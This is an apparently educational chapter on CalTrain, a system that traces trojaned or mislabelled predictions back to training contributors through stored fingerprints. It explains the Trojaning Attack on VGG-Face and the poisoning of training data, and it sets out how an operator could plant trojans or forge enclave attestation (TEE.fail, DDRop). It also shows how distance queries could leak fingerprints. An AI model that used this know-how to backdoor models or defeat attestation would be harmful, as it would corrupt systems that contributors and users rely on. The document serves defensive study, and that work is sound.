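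Wang and colleagues' method, a form of trigger inversion, detected both of the trojaned face recognisers that Liu and colleagues had released, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark. They also found that the models responded to much smaller patterns than the attackers had used. The original square covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered pattern was equivalent to about 311 and appeared in a different part of the image. They attribute this to the attack's choice of particular neurons as targets, because retraining also affects other neurons and so allows a wider range of patterns to set off the trojan.

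The trigger strongly affected activations late in the network. Wang and colleagues looked at the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that reacted most to it. In the model with the square trigger, these neurons averaged 2.14 for clean images and 17.11 for triggered ones. A search for similar examples relies on such shared activations.

Other methods look for traces in the weights. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) notes that the Trojaning Attack leaves a smaller footprint than most attacks because it retrains only part of the network. The paper's test failed to identify the target class in a trojaned speech recogniser, although the weights still showed some of the expected effect.

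A publisher can make later changes easier to detect by hiding a watermark in the weights before releasing the model. *DeepiSign-G* (2024) describes such a watermark and tests it against the Trojaning Attack, using the stand-ins and the square trigger that Liu and colleagues released. After retraining, the model classified 79.80% of triggered images as Buckley. The tampering was detectable from the watermark after a single batch of retraining, before the model had learned to respond to the trigger.

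### Which data the attack poisons

In Liu and colleagues' Trojaning Attack, the attacker builds a poisoned retraining set and adds nothing to the victim's original training data. NIST therefore classifies it as model poisoning, separately from backdoor attacks that poison training data. Gu and colleagues instead call it "a representative data poisoning attack", and they treated the retraining images as part of the training set when they used them to test fingerprinting.

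An attacker who carried out the attack as designed could keep the poisoned examples on their own computer. The original developer could search every photograph used to train VGG-Face without finding a poisoned one. An investigator would instead need to find out who altered the model between its publication and its use.

A contributor to a shared training set could also try a computed trigger, but would first need a trained model to compute it from. The developer's next round of training might also change the neuron the trigger was meant to activate, especially if that training started from scratch. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the trigger would still work better than an arbitrary pattern in that case.

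## The fingerprint record and the query that searches it

Ordinary training keeps no record linking a wrong answer to the photographs that led to it, so CalTrain creates one afterwards by storing the trained model's response to each training example.

### What CalTrain stores

After training, CalTrain runs every training example through the finished model once more. This takes far less work than training. For each example, Gu and colleagues store a linkage record with four fields, [F, Y, S, H]:

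| Field | Content | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fingerprint | Finding the examples that most resemble the mispredicted input |
| Y | Class label | Limiting the search to one class |
| S | Source | Identifying the contributor |
| H | Hash | Checking that a contributor hands over the file used in training |

The fingerprint is a vector that one of the model's last layers computes for the example, scaled to length 1. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5 and is scaled to (0.6, 0.8). Scaling removes the vector's overall size and keeps only the proportions between its entries.

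The hash is a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, so a contributor who supplied a poisoned photograph can't pass off a clean one as the original. A matching hash doesn't show whether the label was right or who altered the image.

Fingerprints are comparable only if the same weights produced them. If the developer trains the model further, they have to run every training example through the new model to replace the stored fingerprints.

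*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) avoids the extra pass by recording a vector for each example during training, along with the example's source file. The vector is a compressed gradient, which describes how the example changes the weights. Recording these vectors made fine-tuning a billion-parameter language model take 2.6% longer. But when Nautival planted backdoors and wrong labels, using the gradients to find them worked no better than comparing the model's internal representations, as CalTrain does.

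### From a wrong answer to the original files

Suppose a face recogniser identifies a photograph of Bob as Alice. CalTrain cannot detect this error, so a user has to notice it. The user runs the photograph through the model again to get its fingerprint and the predicted class, "Alice", and submits both to the database. The user does not have to submit the photograph.

The database selects the records labelled "Alice", calculates the distance from each record's fingerprint to the submitted one, and lists the closest records first. It contains no photographs, so the investigator looks up the sources of the closest records and asks those contributors for the originals. The investigator then checks the hashes and examines the files.

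If the training images returned by the query show various people with the same sticker in the corner, all labelled "Alice", someone has probably planted a trigger. If they show Bob with no sticker, also labelled "Alice", the labels may simply be wrong. If they are genuine photographs of Alice, they don't explain the model's mistake, which may have another cause.

### Measuring the distance

Gu and colleagues use the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to any number of dimensions. For two fingerprints F and G, it is

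d(F, G) = √ Σ_i (F_i − G_i)²

Expanding the square gives

d² = Σ_i F_i² + Σ_i G_i² − 2 Σ_i F_i G_i

Each of the first two sums is 1, because every fingerprint has length 1. The last sum is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so

d² = 2 − 2 cos θ

Ranking fingerprints by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity, which many later studies use. The distance is 0 for vectors pointing the same way, 1.41 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors.

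Here is an example with fingerprints of only two numbers. The mispredicted photograph has the fingerprint (0.6, 0.8), and the database holds four records under the predicted label, two from contributor A and two from contributor B. The distance to B's first record is

√((0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.6)²) = √0.08 = 0.28

The full ranking is:

| Contributor | Stored fingerprint | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
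| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| A | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| A | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 | 1.14 |

The investigator would ask B for its two photographs first. If B had contributed nothing, A's record at 0.89 would have ranked first, despite being a much weaker match. Gu and colleagues set no maximum distance for a match, so the investigator has to judge whether the closest record is close enough to matter. A hospital that supplied 900 of the 1,000 examples in a class will fill most of the list for many ordinary mistakes, simply because it has so many records there.

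Scaling the vectors matters more for the dot product than for L2 distance. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested how often the training example that a measure ranked first belonged to the class the model predicted. With vectors from the last hidden layer, the layer just below the class scores, the average was 88.8% for cosine similarity, 88.0% for unscaled L2 distance and only 57.9% for the unscaled dot product, Σ_i F_i G_i. A training example with unusually large numbers can have a high dot product with almost any input.

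### Time and storage

The test of fingerprinting used VGG-Face, which was created by Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman. Their paper, *Deep Face Recognition*, describes a training collection of 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people. Each fingerprint in the test had 2,622 numbers. At four bytes per number, the fingerprints take up about 10.5 kilobytes per photograph and 27 gigabytes for the whole collection. The other three fields take up very little space.

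A query searches only one person's photographs, about 1,000 on average. That takes about 2.6 million subtractions and as many multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Searching all 2,622 classes would take about 6.8 billion of each. The number of operations is proportional to both the number of records and the length of the fingerprint.

Gu and colleagues ran their queries with SciPy, a general-purpose scientific library for Python. Specialised libraries can search much larger collections. *FastIF* (2020) uses one to find the training examples whose feature vectors are closest to an input, then runs a slower calculation on only those examples. Some libraries speed up queries by organising the vectors in advance, so that the input isn't compared with every record. This can miss a close match, which matters if the missed record is the only one from a second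 attacker.

### From resemblance to cause

A query finds training examples that resemble the mispredicted input, but the investigator wants to know which examples caused the mistake. Gu and colleagues assume that the two are connected. They "model the causality relation by measuring the distance of embeddings", because similar embeddings mean that two inputs activate similar features in the network.

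The paper defines a cause by comparing two models. A model trained only on normal data identifies a triggered photograph of Bob correctly. A second model, trained on the same data plus poisoned examples, calls it "Alice". The poisoned examples are the only difference in the data, so they are responsible for the change. In a real investigation, only the second model exists, so the query uses distances in that model to guess what we would have learned by training the first.

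The guess is reasonable for triggers because of how training changes the weights. As explained earlier, an update changes Alice's weights by an amount proportional to (y − p)h. If the model trains on example i, Alice's score for another input with feature vector h therefore changes by about

η (y_i − p_i) (h_i · h)

where η is the size of the training step. This ignores the simultaneous changes in earlier layers. The dot product h_i · h is large when the two inputs strongly activate the same features.

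Suppose the feature vector has four numbers, for Alice's face, Bob's face, Carol's face and the trigger, in that order. A photograph of Bob with the trigger is (0, 1, 0, 1). A poisoned photograph of Carol, with the trigger and the label "Alice", is (0, 0, 1, 1), and a clean photograph of Alice is (1, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of Bob's photograph with Carol's is 1 because both contain the trigger, so training on Carol's photograph raises the score for "Alice" on Bob's photograph. The dot product of Bob's photograph with Alice's is 0. If the vectors are scaled to length 1, Bob's photograph is 1.00 from Carol's and 1.41 from Alice's, so the poisoned photograph responsible for the higher score is also the closer of the two.

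*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) describes the same division in real networks. A trojaned model recognises clean examples of the target class mainly by that class's features, and triggered inputs mainly by the trigger's features.

The formula also includes the model's error on the training example at that moment, y_i − p_i, which distance leaves out. If the model already labels an example correctly with near certainty, training on it changes almost nothing, however close it is to the input. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) makes a similar point about a simple two-class model. An example's effect depends partly on how badly the model fits it and partly on how strongly the rest of the training data resists the change it would make, and a nearest-neighbour search measures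 neither.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, tested the connection by planting a trojan in 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They added a different trigger to 50 images from each class and relabelled those images as the next class, so cats with the cat trigger were labelled "deer". For each of 100 triggered test images, they then ranked training images by the cosine similarity between their feature vectors and the test image's.

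The top 50 images included 98.5% of the 50 responsible images on average, and the top image was always one of them. The three gradient-based comparison methods, which estimate an example's effect on the prediction, found at most 6% of the responsible images. A random selection contained 1.1%, about the rate expected if the search, like CalTrain's, covered one class of roughly 5,000 images.

These conditions favoured a search by resemblance, because the poisoned cat images had the same trigger as the test image and also looked like it. The poisoned examples would have less in common if the trigger were spread over photographs of many different people.

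For ordinary predictions, the link between closeness and cause is much weaker. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) took 500 test images of handwritten digits and 500 from CIFAR-10, found the training images nearest to each, removed them and retrained the model from scratch. The prediction changed for at most 1% of the digits. On CIFAR-10, it changed for 21.2% of the test images after they removed one neighbour and for 19.5% after they removed twenty. If the neighbours had caused the predictions, removing more of them should have changed more predictions. Retraining from scratch can change predictions by itself, which may account for many of the changes on CIFAR-10.

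Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining training images usually contain enough information to replace the missing ones. Only the other poisoned examples can replace a planted trigger in this way. The examples a query returns are therefore best treated as suspects, which an investigator can check with the retraining test described earlier.

### Searching only the predicted class

CalTrain compares the mispredicted input only with training examples that have the predicted label. If a trojan has one target class, this restriction excludes none of the poisoned examples that train the model to give the attacker's answer, because they all have that label. The same is true of the clean-label attacks described earlier.

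The restriction also removes misleading matches. In the example with four features, a clean photograph of Bob is (0, 1, 0, 0). After scaling, its distance from the triggered photograph of Bob is 0.77, compared with 1.00 for the poisoned photograph of Carol. A search of every class would therefore rank Bob's correctly labelled photographs first. Training on those photographs taught the model to recognise Bob, which made the mistake less likely.

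But a classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so it can make a mistake because the correct class's score is too low. Suppose a careless contributor has filed Bob's photographs under twenty other names, none of them Alice's. For each photograph, y is 0 in the update to Bob's weights, so they change in proportion to −p h. All these photographs lower Bob's score for his own face, while the score for each of the twenty names rises only a little. If Alice looks somewhat like Bob, her score may now be the highest for a photograph of him. A query would then search only Alice's records and return genuine photographs of her, missing the mislabelled ones, which are all in other classes.

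*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method that returns both training examples that supported the prediction and examples from other classes that opposed it. Distance alone can't make this distinction because it has no sign. An investigator who suspects an error like the one with Bob's photographs could run a second query under the correct name, "Bob", but would still miss photographs filed under the other twenty names. To find those, the investigator would have to search every class and check for faces whose names don't match.

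### Which layer the fingerprint comes from

Gu and colleagues take the fingerprint from what they call the penultimate layer, "the layer before the softmax layer". Many researchers use "penultimate layer" for the last hidden layer, whose output is the feature vector. In VGG-Face, these are different layers. A copy of its layer definition, which the user gaving posted on GitHub, lists the end of the network as follows:

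| Layer | Numbers it outputs |
|---|---:|
| fc6 | 4,096 |
| fc7 | 4,096 |
| fc8 | 2,622 |
| Softmax | 2,622 |

Gu and colleagues report that the penultimate layer has 2,622 dimensions. That matches fc8, which computes one class score for each of the 2,622 people. The feature vector from fc7 would have 4,096 dimensions. The penultimate layer is fc8 if softmax counts as a separate layer, but fc7 if fc8 and softmax together count as the output layer.

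The networks that Gu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 also suggest that CalTrain's fingerprint consists of scaled class scores. Both networks end with a convolutional layer of 10 filters and a step that averages each filter's output, which leaves 10 numbers for softmax. Gu and colleagues built CalTrain on Darknet, an open-source neural-network framework. In Darknet's documentation, *Train a Classifier on CIFAR-10* describes the same arrangement and explains that the last convolutional layer has 10 filters because there are 10 classes, and that the averages are the network's 10 predictions.

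One argument for using class scores is that they keep everything relevant to the final decision. If a difference in the feature vector has no effect on any class score, it can't have affected the answer. Class scores also take up less space in VGG-Face, since fingerprints from fc7 would need about 43 gigabytes for the whole collection instead of 27.

The drawback is that different causes can produce the same scores. In the example with four features, suppose each person's score is 1, plus 5 if their own face is in the photograph, and that the trigger adds 8 to Alice's score. These are the values from the earlier explanation of how a trigger overrules a face. The scores for Alice, Bob and Carol are then (9, 6, 1) for the triggered photograph of Bob, (9, 1, 6) for the poisoned photograph of Carol, and (6, 1, 1) for the clean photograph of Alice. The distances from Bob's photograph are:

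| Photograph stored under "Alice" | Distance between feature vectors | Distance between class scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carol with the trigger (poisoned) | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Alice without the trigger (clean) | 1.41 | 0.42 |

The poisoned photograph ranks first when the search compares feature vectors, but the innocent one ranks first when it compares class scores. The feature vector has separate numbers for Alice's face and the trigger, but both raise the same class score, so a high score for Alice doesn't show which of them caused it. The remaining differences in the scores depend mostly on whose face is in the photograph.

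This example has only three classes. In VGG-Face, a trigger may also shift many of the other 2,621 scores in a way that photographs of the target person don't, and that shared pattern could still bring poisoned examples together. A model with few classes has much less room for such a pattern. A spam filter with two classes has only two scores, so scaling them to length 1 reduces every training email, whatever its content, to a point on a circle.

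Scaling also affects class scores in ways that have little to do with the model's answer. Doubling the scores (9, 6, 1) to (18, 12, 2) leaves the fingerprint unchanged, although the probability of Alice rises from 95.2% to 99.8%. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but moves the fingerprint by 0.34, which is more than the distance to the closest record in the example with contributors A and B.

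Experiments on other networks don't settle which layer is better for tracing a trojan. Yadav and Chaudhuri checked how often the nearest training image had the label the model predicted. On CIFAR-10, it did 88.1% of the time with class scores and 87.7% with the features just below them. But CalTrain's query already limits the search to the predicted label, so the layer has to distinguish groups within a class.

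Hanawa and colleagues tested this more directly. They randomly merged the original classes of a dataset into two large ones and trained a model on the merged labels, so its class scores were only two numbers per example. They then checked whether the training example most similar to each test example came from the same original class. With cosine similarity in the last hidden layer, it did 63.6% of the time on average. Combining all the hidden layers raised this to 73.8%, so the earlier layers contained information about subgroups that the last one had lost.

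Triggered inputs can also become harder to distinguish from clean examples of the target class towards the end of a network. Jebreel and colleagues compared both groups, layer by layer, with the average clean example of that class. In the second half of the network, the clean examples moved towards the average first, and the triggered inputs followed once the trigger took effect. The gap between the groups was widest between these two shifts. In a traffic-sign recogniser trojaned with the *BadNets* method, the groups were similar again by the last feature layer.

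Jebreel and colleagues therefore looked for the layer where clean examples moved most sharply towards their class, and used that layer and the two before it. Across six attacks on the traffic-sign recogniser, the method detected practically all triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.92% of clean ones. It screens new inputs rather than training data, but CalTrain could store fingerprints from the same layers.

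For VGG-Face, fc6 would be a natural layer to try, because the Trojaning Attack's trigger activates a chosen neuron there. The trigger's effect then passes through the two layers that the attacker retrained before it reaches the class scores. Storing fc6, fc7 and the class scores would take 10,814 numbers, or about 43 kilobytes, per photograph. An investigator could then run the same query on each layer and see whether the same contributors ranked highest. Gu and colleagues report results for only one layer.

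## Holding contributors to account without seeing their data

CalTrain stores fingerprints instead of the training examples because its contributors can't show anyone else their data. *GPU Travelling* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that want to train a cancer-detection model together but must keep patients' records confidential. Banks have a similar problem with customer data.

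Federated learning keeps contributors' records private but prevents anyone from tracing errors to them. Gu and colleagues designed CalTrain to provide both confidentiality and accountability. It collects everyone's encrypted data on one server and decrypts it only inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor protects even from the computer's owner and operating system. CalTrain creates enclaves using Intel SGX, a feature of some Intel processors.

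### From encrypted scans to a trained model

The contributors first agree on the training program and the network. Each then uses remote attestation to check that the server is running that program in a genuine enclave. The processor signs a description of the code it has loaded, and the contributor compares this with the agreed code. If they match, the contributor sends the enclave a secret key over an encrypted connection. Because of a licensing issue with Intel, the CalTrain prototype skipped attestation and assumed it had succeeded.

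Each hospital encrypts its scans with its key and adds an authentication tag, a short code calculated from the data and the key. The labels remain readable. The enclave discards any batch whose tag is wrong. This keeps out data from strangers and data altered in transit, but not poisoned scans from a registered hospital. The enclave then decrypts the scans, mixes the contributors' data and trains on it.

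SGX enclaves couldn't use a graphics processor, the chip that does most of the computation in modern training, and they had only 128 megabytes of protected memory. The weights of just two layers of VGG-Face, fc7 and fc8, take up about 110 megabytes.

CalTrain therefore splits the network. The early layers run inside the enclave and pass their output to the later layers, which run outside on faster hardware. The later layers finish the prediction and send back the error signal used to adjust the early layers' weights. After training, each contributor receives the whole model, with the early layers encrypted under that contributor's key, so the server's operator never has a readable copy of them. A second enclave then uses the whole model to create the linkage records.

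### Where to split the network

The operator can read everything that leaves the first enclave, so the output of the early layers must not reveal the pictures. To test this, Gu and colleagues turned each layer's outputs into images and gave them to a separate classifier. If it gave such an image nearly the same class probabilities as the original picture, the content was still recognisable. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

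D = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the probability of class k for the original picture and q_k is the probability for the image made from the layer's output. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of Alice probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% for Alice, Bob and Carol. If it gives the layer's image 80%, 15% and 5%, D is 0.07, and the face is still recognisable. A classifier with no information would give each person a probability of one third, which makes D 0.82. Gu and colleagues regard a layer as safe when D is at least this value.

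They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and repeated the test after each of twelve passes through the data. After every pass, some outputs of the first three layers were recognisable. From layer 4 onwards, D was at least about as high as for a classifier with no information. They therefore recommend keeping the first four layers in the enclave. Contributors can repeat the test during training and agree to move the split.

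With the enclave, a 10-layer network reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the 18-layer network 83%, the same as without it. Training took 6% longer with two convolutional layers inside the enclave, 22% longer with all ten, and 8.1% longer at the recommended split. Gu and colleagues list no graphics processor in their test server, so they apparently compared CalTrain with ordinary training on the same processor. The results don't show how much slower CalTrain would be than training on a graphics processor.

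The leakage test also has a weakness, because it shows only that a ready-made classifier can't recognise single images from layer 4. An attacker could combine all of that layer's outputs and train a network to reconstruct the picture. Layer 4 of the 18-layer network outputs 25,088 numbers for a CIFAR-10 picture, which enters the network as 2,352.

### Turning a fingerprint back into a picture

Someone who steals the linkage records gets a fingerprint for every scan. Gu and colleagues argue that the thief can't reconstruct the scans from these, because the known methods require access to the model. One method adjusts an image's pixels until its fingerprint matches the stolen one, much as Liu and colleagues computed their triggers. Another trains a second network on pairs of pictures and fingerprints. Contributors have the model but can't use these methods without the fingerprints, and an operator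 who has the fingerprints lacks the model's early layers.

This argument depends on keeping the fingerprints separate from the decrypted model. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint is not designed to be impossible to reverse. If one contributor gives the operator a decrypted copy of the model, the operator can try to reconstruct the training data from the fingerprints or from the recorded outputs of layer 4.

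In CalTrain, Gu and colleagues expect contributors not to share the model, since this could expose their own data. But a contributor that joined only to plant poison may have no data worth protecting. Zhao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CalTrain, explicitly count collusion between a contributor and the operator as a threat, and CalTrain's argument doesn't hold against it.

The quality of a reconstruction would depend on how many numbers the fingerprint contains. A huge range of images would match the 10 numbers in a CIFAR-10 fingerprint. An image reconstructed from a VGG-Face fingerprint would have to match all 2,622 numbers, whereas each of Liu and colleagues' stand-ins had to match only one of the model's outputs.

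An attacker who has the model, the stolen records and a copy of a patient's scan may not need to reconstruct anything. They can compute the scan's fingerprint and look for an exact match in the records. A match reveals that the scan was in the training data, and the label stored with it may reveal the diagnosis.

The query service could also leak fingerprints if it returned exact distances. As shown earlier, the distance d between a stored fingerprint F and a submitted one G satisfies d² = 2 − 2 Σ_i F_i G_i. The user knows G and d, so each query gives one linear equation for the entries of F. If the same record keeps appearing in the results, 2,622 suitable queries are enough to calculate a VGG-Face fingerprint. Limiting the number of queries and returning only a ranking would make this harder.

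### When a contributor won't hand over the file

An investigator can use the hash in a linkage record to detect a swapped file, but not to force a contributor to submit one. CalTrain assumes that everyone has agreed to cooperate. A malicious contributor could claim to have deleted the file, and an honest hospital might really have deleted it at a patient's request. In either case, the investigator would have only a source, a label and a distance. That might justify leaving the contributor out of the next model, but it is weak evidence for an accusation.

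The contributors could agree in advance that the server will keep the encrypted files and that an enclave may decrypt the few under suspicion. A contributor's refusal would then do less damage, but the data would be somewhat less confidential.

Even an obvious trigger in a file doesn't show who added it. An intruder who uses a hospital's upload system sends data with a valid tag, so the linkage record is the same as if the hospital had planted the poison itself. A malicious contributor can also falsely claim a break-in. To distinguish these cases, the investigator needs evidence from outside CalTrain, such as the hospital's access logs or the original scan in its archive.

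The authentication tag is also weaker evidence than a digital signature. The hospital and the enclave share one key, so anyone who extracts that key from the enclave can create poisoned data in the hospital's name. With a signature, only the hospital would hold the signing key.

### When the operator plants the trojan

CalTrain's later layers run on hardware that the operator controls. *GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022) points out that an operator in this position can insert a trojan by changing the weights in the last training step. The Trojaning Attack needs to change only the later layers, which CalTrain leaves unprotected. If the operator used this attack, a query would still return the closest records even if every contributor's data were clean, and the investigator might suspect an innocent hospital.

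In *GINN*, a graphics processor outside the enclave calculates how the weights should change, and the enclave applies the changes. The enclave checks a random sample of the calculations by repeating them. If it checks 1% of the steps, it has only a 1% chance of catching any one false result. The enclave therefore limits how much a single step can change the model, so an attacker has to interfere many times. An attacker who needs 700 false results has a 0.99^700 chance of escaping detection, or about 0.09%.

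This was 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely inside an enclave. However, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues give the graphics processor readable training data and assume that the data contains no poison, so hospitals could not use *GINN* without changing it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) divides the work similarly for graphics processors that have no protection of their own.

### Enclaves with graphics processors

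Newer hardware makes the split unnecessary. NVIDIA introduced protection for graphics processors with its H100 generation. It works with a confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP), which extends enclave protection to a whole virtual computer. The graphics processor blocks outside access to its protected memory and exchanges encrypted data with the virtual machine. All the layers can then run under protection, so the operator no longer sees the output of layer 4 or controls the later layers.

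The slowdown depends on how the processors communicate. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on four protected graphics processors took on average 8.68 times as long as unprotected training, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL, because the processors had to encrypt and check many small messages. Combining these into larger messages cut GPT-2-XL's training time to 3.03 times that of unprotected training.

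Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured much smaller slowdowns on eight newer B200 processors in one machine. Training took 11% to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. The two studies used different hardware, models and ways of dividing the work, so the smaller slowdowns can't be attributed to the new processors alone. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, did not measure training across several machines. Protection blocks the usual direct transfers between a graphics processor and the network card, which could slow training across machines.

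Zhao and colleagues avoid sending contributors' data over a network by connecting a protected H100 GPU to each contributor's virtual machine in turn, within a data centre. The GPU loads each dataset directly, then returns to a separate virtual machine that runs the training. Loading 512 megabytes of data this way was at least 4.5 times as fast as sending it over an encrypted network connection.

Attestation can also cover the training data. In *ML Property Attestation using TEEs*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues use enclaves to certify which data a model was trained on and how it was trained. This kind of certificate could confirm that the examples in the linkage records are the ones used in training, but not that they are free of poison.

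Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts the content of commands but leaves some information about them readable and open to changes. An attacker who controls the host computer might be able to repeat, reorder or omit commands. The researchers could not fully check how the system protects training data and model weights in transit, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed.

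### Attacks on the hardware

CalTrain assumes that the operator can't break into the processor, but recent attacks target the memory outside it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that records traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The traffic is encrypted, but identical data at the same address produces the same encrypted values. By matching these repeated values, the researchers extracted the keys that Intel machines use for attestation. They could then pass both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection.

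*TEE.fail* works on DDR5 memory, whereas two attacks published a month earlier worked only on the older DDR4 (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, both of which a server's operator has. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products protect against.

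In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a $159 device that drops selected memory writes, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, they used it to give a backdoored virtual machine the attestation of a legitimate one. XCA's *Mior* (2026) uses software alone to read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP, or to forge their attestation.

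Contributors may also send their keys to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection after the user has verified a genuine server, so the user encrypts data for a compromised one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

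For a system like CalTrain, a forged attestation could undermine both confidentiality and accountability. Hospitals would send their keys to a server without a real enclave. The server's operator could then decrypt their scans, create poisoned examples in their names and alter the linkage records. Some confidential-computing providers have responded by verifying that a server is in a secure data centre. Hospitals that rely on this check have to trust the people who run the data centre as well as the processor.

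## The test on a trojaned face recogniser, and what a full test needs

To test fingerprinting, Gu and colleagues needed a trojaned model and the examples that had trojaned it. They found both in Liu and colleagues' release for the Trojaning Attack, in which the attacker computes a trigger from a trained model and then retrains the model to respond to it. The release contained the altered VGG-Face model, the poisoned retraining images, and test photographs with the trigger already added.

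### Searching Buckley's class

Gu and colleagues downloaded the original VGG-Face photographs of the target, A. J. Buckley, and merged them with the poisoned images, which are also labelled as Buckley. They converted the trojaned model to a format CalTrain could use and confirmed that its predictions on the triggered test photographs had not changed. They then computed the fingerprints and searched the merged class for the images closest to each triggered test photograph.

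They did not train a model for this experiment. The trojan came from Liu and colleagues, who retrained the face recogniser on computed stand-ins for the missing photographs and put the trigger on half of them. A contributor who poisons a shared training set would usually supply a much smaller share of the data, mixed with everyone else's from the start. The experiment therefore tests the query, but not on the kind of poisoning CalTrain was designed to trace.

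Gu and colleagues also plotted the fingerprints of Buckley's class. Each fingerprint has 2,622 numbers, so they used locally linear embedding to reduce it to two. This method describes each point as a weighted mixture of its nearest neighbours, then finds positions on a plane that preserve those mixtures as well as possible. In the plot, the triggered test images generally overlap with the poisoned training images, and both groups lie apart from the clean photographs.

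The overlap is encouraging because the poisoned images are artificial, while the test images are real photographs with a trigger added. The two groups look very different, so the trigger is probably what brings them together. But the plotting method preserves only local relationships, so the width of a gap in the plot doesn't reliably show how far apart the original fingerprints are.

### Three queries

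The paper shows the nine nearest training images for three triggered photographs, all of which the model identified as Buckley:

| Person in the triggered photograph | Clean photographs of Buckley | Poisoned images | Mislabelled photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A. J. Buckley | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridley Scott | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Eleanor Tomlinson | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The model correctly labelled Buckley's photograph as "Buckley". The photograph carried the trigger, but its nearest neighbours were all clean photographs of him. For this image, his face apparently influenced the fingerprint more than the trigger did.

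For Ridley Scott's photograph, the poisoned images ranked first, as an investigator would hope. In the earlier example with Alice, Bob and Carol, a search by class scores ranked a clean photograph ahead of the poisoned one. That example had three class scores, while VGG-Face has 2,622.

That result is less impressive if most of the images in the class were poisoned. The paper doesn't give the number of poisoned images, but Liu and colleagues needed stand-ins for 2,622 people. If the class contained one triggered stand-in per person and the 740 photographs of Buckley that were still available, 78% of its images were poisoned. Nine images chosen at random would then all be poisoned about 11% of the time. They would all be unpoisoned less than once in 800,000 tries, so the result for Buckley's photograph is much stronger evidence that the fingerprints separate the two groups.

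The neighbours of Eleanor Tomlinson's photograph included three photographs of women wrongly labelled as Buckley in VGG-Face. Gu and colleagues conclude that the poisoned and mislabelled images both caused the model's mistake. They did not test this, and the trigger alone could explain the mistake. A simple first check would be to run her photograph without the trigger through the same model. If the model no longer classified her as Buckley, the mislabelled photographs alone could not have caused the mistake.

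Gu and colleagues describe the three cases as representative and put the complete results online, but the paper gives no totals. Only two of the three are mispredictions. Even if they had chosen those two at random, finding poison both times would only show, with 95% confidence, that the method fails on at most 78% of mispredictions. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 randomly chosen mispredictions without a failure.

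### The errors in Buckley's original photographs

Finding the three women led Gu and colleagues to inspect all 1,000 entries for Buckley in the original VGG-Face collection. They found that 49.7% were correct, 24.3% were apparently mislabelled, and 26.0% were links that no longer worked. The 243 apparently mislabelled images were about a third of the 740 they could retrieve. The share among all 1,000 could be from 24.3% to 50.3%, depending on how many of the missing images were mislabelled.

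Parkhi and colleagues had labelled the collection partly automatically, which saved work but made the labels less accurate. *VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) describes a curated version from which annotators removed wrong labels. It has about 305 images per person instead of 1,000, though the curators may have discarded some correct images too. When Cao and colleagues collected their own photographs, their automatic filter tended to fail on couples and band members who always appear together in public. The women in Buckley's class may have been included for a similar reason, for instance because they were colleagues who appeared in the same pictures.

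One person's photographs are not enough to estimate the error rate for the other 2,621 people. *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (2018) estimated the share of wrong labels in several face collections, but left out VGG-Face because it was expected to have the same "search-engine bias" as another collection, MS-Celeb-1M.

Some of the wrong photographs may also have appeared after VGG-Face was trained, because the collection consists of links and face coordinates, and a website can replace the picture behind a link. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that VGG-Face comes without cryptographic hashes, so users can't check whether a downloaded image is the original. In LAION-400M, a much larger collection of links, they found that about 175 million images had changed within roughly five months of its release. They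 saw no sign of an attack in the domains they sampled.

If websites had replaced the pictures of the three women in this way, those pictures would not have been in the training data, so they could not have contributed to the mistake about Tomlinson. The hash in CalTrain's linkage record would show whether they were in the training data, but only if someone had recorded it when the model was trained.

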